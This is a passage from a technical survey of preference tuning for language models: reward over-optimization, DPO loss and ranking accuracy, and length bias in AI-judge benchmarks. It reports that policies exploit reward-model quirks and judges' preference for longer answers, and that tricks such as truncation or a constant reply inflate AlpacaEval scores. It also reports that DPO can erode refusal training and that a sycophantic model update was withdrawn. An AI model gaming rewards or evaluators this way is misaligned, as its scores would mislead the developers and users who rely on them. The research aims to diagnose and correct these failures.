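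Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL distance. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the match is weak evidence for the formula. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss function, which doesn't constrain the policy enough. Many policies can satisfy the same preference pairs, and some write bad summaries.

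Longer summaries were an obvious suspect, but adding a correction for length to the training objective did not prevent the decline.

### Does a better reward model produce a better policy?

If reward models' errors cause over-optimization, choosing the most accurate reward model should reduce it. Developers often choose by accuracy on a benchmark such as *RewardBench 2*. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25% on those.

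Accuracy on the benchmark predicts the results of best-of-$n$ sampling well. When 113 reward models chose among 16 responses to each prompt in seven other tests, their average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores. PPO runs with 17 reward models all started from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below average different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

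| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, with preferences reversed on purpose | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different starting model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same starting model, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

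The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were the best at choosing among finished responses, but PPO training with them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points.

Across all 17 reward models, the published scores give a correlation of 0.72 between the benchmark and the PPO result, but without the three models that learned from reversed preferences, the correlation is −0.72. Benchmark scores can be used to identify a broken reward model, but here they did not rank the working ones correctly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and RLHF results among top reward models.

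The negative figure comes mostly from the mismatch between the policy and the reward models in the last two rows, so it does not mean that accuracy does harm. *RewardBench 2* advises developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of using the published reward model directly.

### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer another reason why accuracy predicts best-of-$n$ results better than training results. Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are, which the researchers measure by the reward variance,

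$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big],$$

the spread of rewards among the responses the policy is likely to write.

Suppose a policy gives equal probability to three answers. One reward model scores them −1, 0 and 1, and another scores them −0.01, 0 and 0.01. Both may rank the answers perfectly, but the second model's reward variance is 10,000 times lower, so it provides almost no training signal about which answer to favour. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average variance. Here, that lower bound is about 22 times higher for the second reward model.

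To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with six reward models and used a seventh, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. Five had learned from ArmoRM's labels in the usual way. They built the sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and low variance. They put all the rewards on a common scale and measured the gains after one pass through the training prompts.

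| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in training reward | Correlation with gain in ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on the dataset's responses | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Variance predicted the gain in training reward almost perfectly, but predicting the gain in ground-truth reward also required accuracy. The negative correlations for accuracy are partly due to the artificial sixth reward model and might not appear in an ordinary collection of reward models. Still, it shows that perfect accuracy is not enough for fast training. In the first few passes, training on some of the less accurate reward models raised the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground truth itself. With longer training, this advantage disappeared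 and the ground-truth reward could start to fall.

A second experiment, with publicly available reward models, shows that the size of a reward gain can be misleading. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy tested and produced the largest increase in training reward, but it was inaccurate, and the ground-truth reward did not rise to match. Which reward model worked best varied from policy to policy.

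### A larger reward model as the "true" reward

Some papers report scores from a larger reward model instead of human ratings. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained policies to do well when users take the best of several responses, or when attackers look for the worst. They used a reward model based on PaLM-2 S for training and the larger PaLM-2 M to compute what they call "true rewards" for evaluation. They then reported how often the tuned policy beat its starting model on these "true rewards". Their method improved on the best alternatives by up to 3 points for helpfulness, 5 for harmlessness and 8 for summarization.

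Balashankar and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model's preferences differ from people's. But they note that it matched 76–78% of the human labels in the three preference datasets, and that human raters in earlier studies often agreed with one another less than 77% of the time.

The larger model, like the separate evaluation reward in Song and colleagues' PRO paper, guards against policies that merely exploit quirks of the training reward. The evaluation also scores all the methods the same way, which makes their ranking more credible than any single win rate.

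But the larger model is not a gold standard in Gao and colleagues' sense. Their gold model generated the labels, so it was correct by definition and every disagreement counted as the proxy's error. In *InfAlign*, both reward models were trained on the same human preference datasets and belong to the same model family, so they may share the labellers' biases. Bai and colleagues' test was similar but had less overlap, since their two reward models were trained on different comparisons.

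The accuracy figure describes ordinary pairs of responses, so it is weak evidence about responses from a policy that has trained hard against a similar reward model. Agreement of 77% between a model and people also differs from 77% agreement among people, because individual raters' disagreements tend to cancel out over many comparisons, whereas a policy can exploit a consistent error in a reward model on every prompt. Human comparisons at a few KL distances, like those Stiennon and colleagues collected, would show whether people also see the gains of 3 to 8 points.

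## DPO: falling loss, ranking accuracy and win rate

DPO has no separate reward model, so researchers have no reward score to plot beside human ratings. They can instead track the loss or count the preference pairs that the model gets right. But a model can get a pair right in two senses, and neither measures the quality of the text it writes.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes this objective is

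$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Both responses to a prompt have the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels out of the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model. The remaining term is the *implicit reward*, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Putting it into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

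$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

A response has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. The loss on a pair falls whenever the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. This can happen even if the preferred response remains the less probable of the two, or becomes less probable than it was before.

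### Implicit reward accuracy, ranking accuracy and win rate

*Implicit reward accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. *Ranking accuracy* is the share in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Both use existing responses, while a win rate uses new ones that the model writes.

The table shows one preference pair during two possible training runs, with $\beta = 0.1$. The numbers are invented, and the model starts as a copy of the reference model.

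| Quantity | Start | After run 1 | After run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred response | −60 | −58 | −65 |
| Log-probability, rejected response | −50 | −56 | −70 |
| Implicit reward, preferred response | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Implicit reward, rejected response | 0 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.371 | 0.201 |
| Implicit reward correct? | tie | yes | yes |
| Ranking correct? | no | no | yes |

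In run 1, the gap between the implicit rewards is 0.8, and $-\log\sigma(0.8) = 0.371$. The loss has almost halved, and the implicit reward is now higher for the preferred response. But the model is still about seven times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one, because $e^{-56}/e^{-58} = e^2 \approx 7.4$.

Confusing the two accuracies can make training look more successful than it was. *AgenticGen* (2026), a paper on a system for making video advertisements, reports that DPO raised "preference accuracy" on drafts from 50.64% to 58.34%. It scored the DPO model by implicit reward and the SFT baseline by probability. On the pair in run 1, that method would record a change from wrong to right even though the ranking stayed the same. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from the change of measure.

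Implicit rewards can also be inaccurate on new kinds of data. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models generalize across diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while the best explicit 8B reward model reached about 70%.

### When both responses become less probable

In run 2, the loss is lower still and both accuracies are correct, but the model is about 150 times less likely to write the preferred response than it was at the start. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement*, where the loss falls but the preferred responses become less probable on average. The lost probability goes to other responses, so displacement is benign if those are as good as the preferred response and catastrophic if they are much worse.

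When a preferred and a rejected response are similar, lowering the probability of the rejected one can also lower that of the preferred one, because both probabilities depend on the same parameters. Rafailov and colleagues had described the DPO update as raising the probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones.

Razin and colleagues showed this in training runs that each used a single prompt with one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. For the loss to fall at the same time, the probability of "Never" had to fall by an even larger factor. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the change was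 benign because much of that probability went to variants such as "yes".

The researchers explain these results using the vectors that a model assigns to its output words. Training pushes the model along the difference between the preferred and rejected words' vectors. If the words have similar meanings, subtraction removes much of what their vectors share, and pushing the model in the remaining direction may make an unrelated or opposite word more likely.

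For longer responses, a similarity score compares the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses. This score correctly predicted which groups of training pairs would cause the most displacement, where training makes preferred responses less probable. Training on pairs with low scores made the preferred responses more probable. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as training data.

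Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or non-refusals, with refusals preferred. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops were similar on the test requests.

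Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the problem. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Displacement may often be benign outside safety training, since DPO-type methods regularly improve models' ability to follow instructions.

### The alignment gap

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) measured the ranking accuracy of public models trained with DPO or RLHF. Most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. UltraFeedback required the model to put four responses in exactly the right order, which random guessing would achieve about 4% of the time, so a low score on that dataset is weaker evidence of poor ranking.

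To see how much of the shortfall was avoidable, Chen and colleagues calculated the ranking a model would have if training had worked perfectly. Let $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model's probability of writing $y_w$ divided by its probability of writing $y_l$, and let $\rho^*$ be the same ratio for the ideal policy, which DPO and RLHF share. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$, then

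$$\rho^* = \rho_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The *idealized ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs for which $\rho^*$ is above 1. It can be less than 100% because the KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference model that may rank pairs wrongly. In the pair from the table, the reference model gives the rejected response $e^{10}$ times the probability of the chosen one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy ranks this pair correctly only if more than 73.1% of people prefer the chosen response.

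The *alignment gap* is the difference between idealized and actual accuracy. Chen and colleagues calculated it on the AlpacaFarm dataset, trying a range of values for $\beta$. The table gives the median idealized accuracy.

| Model | Actual | Idealized | Actual, adjusted for length | Idealized, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
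| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gap ranges from 19 to 59 points, partly because of response length. Every extra token lowers a response's total probability, and people often prefer longer responses, so a model can score below 50% without favouring bad answers. Using the average probability per token removes this effect, but nobody knows how to sample text from such averages, so the adjusted accuracy doesn't describe what the model would write. The idealized figures may also be too high. They depend on $\alpha$, whose estimate is close to 1 when the few people who rated a pair all agreed, even if a larger group would have been divided.

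Chen and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked how it ranked pairs from the training data. When validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had originally ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

Let $c$ be the log of the factor by which the reference model favours the rejected response. The model ranks a pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. For the pair in the table, $c = 10$ and the threshold is 0.313, so a loss of 0.371 still leaves the ranking wrong. If the reference model favoured the rejected response by a factor of $e^{50}$, the loss would have to fall below 0.007.

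### When DPO and RLHF are equivalent

DPO and RLHF have the same ideal policy, but the proof assumes perfect training, accurate preference shares and a model that can represent any policy. Recent work examines what happens without these assumptions.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two methods share an objective only if the ideal RLHF policy ranks every pair correctly. For the pair in the table, this again requires more than 73.1% of people to favor the preferred response. Below this threshold, the ideal RLHF policy still ranks the pair incorrectly, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit.

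This argument depends on how the data records preferences. If 70% of people prefer a response and the data contains their votes in that proportion, the DPO loss reaches its minimum at a finite margin, which is also the RLHF solution. The margin grows without limit only if the data contains a single verdict for each pair. Most datasets do, so the problem is real. But a flexible enough reward model trained on the same verdicts would have it too, because its loss has the same form.

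Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$. This is a doubtful test of the condition because the average reward gap they used works out to 0.02, which in the Bradley–Terry model means people choose the preferred response 50.5% of the time. The rewards were probably on the wrong scale. If so, most of the violating pairs are ones that the reference model already ranked wrongly.

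Their remedy was to add a margin to the DPO loss, which raised the win rate on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard from 28.9% to 32.6%. The margin helped much more when they deliberately made the reference model worse by training it on rejected responses from a fifth of the data. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was then 27.6% with the margin and 17.2% with ordinary DPO. The quality of the reference model therefore matters in practice, even if the 45.5% figure is unreliable.

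*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies models that are too limited to represent the ideal solution. It assumes unlimited data and measures performance as true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the ideal policy | DPO and RLHF are equal | DPO is at least as good |
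| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

Experiments with a small GPT-2 model broadly matched these predictions. Limited data can give RLHF a further advantage. In a simplified task where the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, the error after $n$ comparisons scales as $k\log d/n$ for a suitable reward model and as $d/n$ for DPO. With $k = 10$ and $d = 1{,}000$, and ignoring constants, DPO would need about 14 times as much data to reach the same error.

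DPO can make a limited policy worse even with unlimited, noise-free data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where the average reward is 1.

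Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the responses with rewards 1 and 0. DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them, which also makes the best response less probable. With $\beta = 2$, it settles near $\theta = 0.5$, and the average reward falls to 0.88. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$ instead. Real language models have billions of parameters, so this example shows only that the failure is possible.

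### Why a better fit can come with worse text

Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate at successive checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B during DPO training. They measured win rate by having GPT-4 judge 500 responses to training prompts. The two measures rose together early in training, but as the model's weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The test loss was still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting. They also trained versions that varied how strongly the reference model's term counted in the loss, and again the two measures moved together only while the model stayed close to the reference model.

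The loss depends on only two responses per prompt, and the model may be extremely unlikely to write either. After run 1 in the table, the chance of it writing either one is less than one in $10^{24}$, and almost everything it writes is outside the data. While the model is near its starting point, changes that favour the preferred response may also favour similar good responses. Later, training can widen the margin in ways that damage the rest of the model's output. Chen and colleagues suspect that this erodes writing ability acquired in pretraining, but they did not test the explanation. Over-optimization in DPO-type methods fits the same pattern, since win rates rise and then fall as KL distance increases.

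Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained Pythia-1B to tell whether a route through a network visits every point once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs. When asked to write routes, the model produced no valid ones, even for networks in its training data.

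The implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so it can rank responses accurately even if the model very rarely produces good ones. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can give every correct response an implicit reward at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model were right once in a billion attempts, the new model could still be right only about once in 45,000.

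This result also bears on why RLHF often does better than DPO. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, found most support for the explanation that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them. RLHF can learn a simple reward model first, then search for a policy that scores well under it. The route experiment contradicts some researchers' further suggestion that implicit rewards are less accurate because the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues instead trace the lower accuracy to a reliance on particular words, which makes implicit rewards less reliable on paraphrased or translated responses.

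### The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath's proof that only a form of win rate is grounded in preference data has two premises:

- *Preference-consistency.* If there is one prompt, and the model and its opponent each always give one response, the model's score must rise with the probability that people prefer its response.
- *Prevalence-consistency.* Each case must count in proportion to how often it occurs. If a model behaves like model A 30% of the time and like model B 70% of the time, its score must be 30% of A's plus 70% of B's. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

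Any model is a mixture of models that always give the same response, so the second premise turns its score into an average over the cases covered by the first. The score must therefore be

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\big]$$

for some increasing function $h$. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy and implicit reward accuracy fail the second premise, because they weight responses by how often they appear in a dataset and not by how often the model writes them.

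The proof allows both the ordinary win rate and a version in which $h$ is the log-odds, which corresponds to average reward under the Bradley–Terry model. The choice can change which model wins. Suppose people prefer model A's responses to the opponent's with probability 60% on every prompt, and model B's with probability 90% on half the prompts and 28% on the rest. A has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% to 59%, but B has the higher average log-odds, 0.63 to 0.41.

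DPO does not directly optimize ranking accuracy or win rate. Its loss can fall because the model ranks the recorded pairs better, even as it shifts probability to bad responses that are not in the data. Generating new pairs throughout training would remove this problem, but the loss would still measure how closely the model's implied preferences match people's, not how often people prefer its responses. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

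Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses has a lower maximum win rate. Suppose half of a model's answers are good and half are bad, and people always prefer a good answer to a bad one but choose at random between two of the same kind. Even perfect fine-tuning on the preferred answers produces a model that gives good answers 75% of the time and beats the original 62.5% of the time. A model that gave only good answers would beat the original 75% of the time.

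RLHF and related methods optimize a form of win rate directly, apart from the KL penalty, so in theory they should do best. In practice they fell short, which Zhang and Ranganath attribute to difficulties in optimization. Supervised fine-tuning performed about as predicted. Across 36 combinations of $h$, $\beta$ and preference model on HH-RLHF, win rates over the starting model ranged from 33.8% to 70.5%, and 15 were below 50%. No choice of $h$ was consistently best. Zhang and Ranganath suggest running such methods several times with different random seeds.

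### Are the data's preferences the target?

The refusal experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment* shows that the preferences in a dataset can differ greatly from what its creators want. The researchers wanted the model to refuse, but in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. A general-purpose reward model chose the better of the two, and choosing at random led to similar results. Most of the training preferences therefore did not indicate whether the model should refuse.

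A win rate on new responses could have revealed the failure, provided the judge preferred refusals to compliance. This is a reason to evaluate what a model writes instead of how well it fits old preference pairs. But with the same judge, a model could also raise its win rate just by phrasing its refusals better, without becoming safer.

Genuine preferences can also be a poor target. Users preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 in A/B tests, so it had a good win rate by their standard, but OpenAI withdrew it. This is consistent with Zhang and Ranganath's proof, which covers only what preference data alone can justify. Developers who also want accuracy or safety need evidence from outside that data.

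## Length and style in win rates given by AI judges

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so papers usually take their win rates from an AI judge. Many of these judges favour longer answers, and preference tuning tends to make answers longer. A model's training signal and reported win rate can therefore both rise because its answers are longer, even if they are no better.

### How three chat benchmarks produce a score

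Papers on preference tuning often report AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench or Arena-Hard. The table gives the settings that their developers described in 2023 and 2024.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 instructions typical of requests to an early chatbot demo | 80 two-turn questions in eight categories | 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena users |
| Opponent | GPT-4 Turbo | None, if the judge grades single answers | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) |
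| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Verdict | Probability that the model's response is better | A grade for each answer | Preference on a five-point scale |
| Score | Average probability | Average grade | Win rate from a Bradley–Terry model |

AlpacaEval 2 uses the same model as opponent and judge, and shows the judge the two responses in random order. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the benchmark's developers did not correct for length at first, because people had shown a similar preference for longer responses in the data the developers analysed. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, the judge's preference could be exploited in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

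In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote ten MT-Bench questions for each category, including writing, coding and mathematics. One mathematics question defines $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$ and asks for $f(2)$, and the follow-up asks where $f(x) = 0$. An AI judge can compare two answers or grade a single answer. Zheng and colleagues warned that grading answers separately can miss subtle differences between them, and that the grades may shift if the judge changes.

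*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, a benchmark drawn from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-4 Turbo rated each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, and the researchers drew two highly rated prompts from each of 250 topics. The judge writes its own solution before comparing the responses, and it sees each pair in both orders, so the 500 prompts give 1,000 verdicts per model.

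Zheng and colleagues also ran an early test of whether judges reward padding. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 insert a reworded copy of the list before the original. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore usually recognize repetition, but tuned models may lengthen their answers in less obvious ways.

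### How much of RLHF's reward gain comes from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA-7B models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has synthetic preferences between replies in conversations.

To separate length from other improvements, they sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide. Let $\Delta R_b$ be the change in average reward within bucket $b$ after PPO, and $w_b$ the share of all responses, from before and after training, that fall in that bucket. The non-length reward gain is

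$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b w_b\,\Delta R_b.$$

Dividing NRG by the overall reward gain gives the share that does not come from longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Overall reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
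| Same share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is a rough estimate, because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few buckets contained responses from both models. The stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, so the 15.1% figure is more reliable, though length still accounts for most of the gain. Stack's higher share may be partly an artefact, because its answers were already close to the length limit before training.

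The researchers then removed the reward model and rewarded length alone:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The reward is highest when a response has exactly $L$ tokens, whatever it contains. The target length $L$ was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared each system with the SFT model on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates, with average tokens in parentheses.

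| System | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

By this measure, a reward model trained on thousands of preferences was no more useful than a reward that only counted tokens. Without the length-only run, a 58% win rate on WebGPT would have looked like evidence that the reward model had learned what makes a good answer.

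However, the judges did not simply choose the longer response. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT responses was longer than the responses from the model trained on the length reward, but did worse with the judges. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Some of the 56% may therefore reflect a real improvement, even though the reward depended only on length.

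Much of the problem came from the reward models. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, and it chose the preferred answer in 61.5% of test pairs. Balancing the training data for length reduced the correlation to −0.13 and accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The Stack reward model kept more of its accuracy, which fell from 70% to 61.9%.

Rescaling the rewards during PPO cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 to 128 tokens, and the judges still preferred the shorter answers to standard PPO's 49% of the time, so the extra length was not always necessary. But none of the changes to PPO stopped answers from growing longer than the SFT model's, and some versions failed to train.

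### Length in DPO

DPO lengthens answers too. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and on the Reddit summaries. The preferred responses in these datasets are only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 against 75.7 tokens on HH-RLHF and 37.9 against 35.2 on Reddit. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

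The implicit reward helps explain how a gap of a few tokens could have such a large effect. It had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on the trained model's own answers. A check on held-out preference pairs would therefore have missed the bias, which appeared only in text unlike the training data.

Park and colleagues' remedy was to subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty gives

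$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)\big].$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$ and the preferred response is 50 tokens longer. The length terms add 0.5, so the loss on that pair starts at 0.47 instead of 0.69, and the pair has less influence on training. If the preferred response is 50 tokens shorter, the loss starts at 0.97 and the pair has more influence.

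GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred responses in the data, using 256 prompts per dataset. At the same $\beta$, the length penalty made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate. Park and colleagues also compared models whose answers had similar average lengths, and those trained with the penalty had higher win rates, by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on Reddit. But those models also had a looser constraint, set by $\beta$, and had moved further from the starting model, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

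In one HH-RLHF run, ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Length and KL distance then kept rising without further gains in win rate. With the length penalty, the win rate improved throughout two epochs and finished higher, with answers about half as long. The researchers suggest that ordinary DPO first learns to exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers and then fails to learn subtler preferences. These results may not hold for other tasks, since Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found that a length correction did not prevent over-optimization on Reddit summaries.

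### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues corrected the metric for length instead of changing the training. Their length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's responses if they were as long as the opponent's. The approach resembles the regression Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries.

The first step is to predict the judge's verdicts with a logistic model. For model $m$, opponent $b$ and prompt $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers $m$'s response $z_m$ to $z_b$ is

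$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{quality}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big).$$

The quality term measures how much better the model is overall. The length term divides the difference in length by its standard deviation, then applies tanh to limit the effect of very large differences. The prompt term accounts for some instructions being harder than others for the opponent.

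One regression on all the models in the leaderboard estimates the prompt difficulties $\gamma_x$. A separate regression for each model then estimates the other coefficients, so adding a model does not change the existing scores. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over the 805 prompts with the length term set to zero.

Suppose a model has a quality term of 0.2 and a length term of 0.6 on every prompt, and ignore the prompt term. Its raw win rate is $\sigma(0.8)$, or 69%, and its controlled win rate is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%. A second model with the same quality term but shorter answers, and a length term of −0.6, would have a raw win rate of 40% and the same controlled win rate.

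Correcting for length greatly reduced the effect of asking for longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, the win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%.

Controlling for length also changed the ranking of preference-tuned models. A DPO-tuned version of Mistral that sampled 16 responses and kept the best had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, but its answers were nearly twice as long. With length controlled, Claude 3 Opus led 40.4% to 30.0%.

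Dubois and colleagues validated the new metric against Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the Spearman rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for a real difference was suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

The benchmark can still be gamed after controlling for length. Dubois and colleagues tested a trick that cuts GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that are much better than the opponent's and about as long. The regression attributed the resulting losses to the short answers' length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%. In 2024, giving every prompt the same unrelated reply achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

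### When a useful answer has to be longer

A complete list of a drug's side effects is longer and more useful than a partial one. Length control treats any benefit that comes with length as bias, whether the extra words are padding or necessary detail. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is also the same for every prompt, so the regression cannot account for questions that need long answers. Dubois and colleagues list the assumption of equal lengths among the method's limitations.

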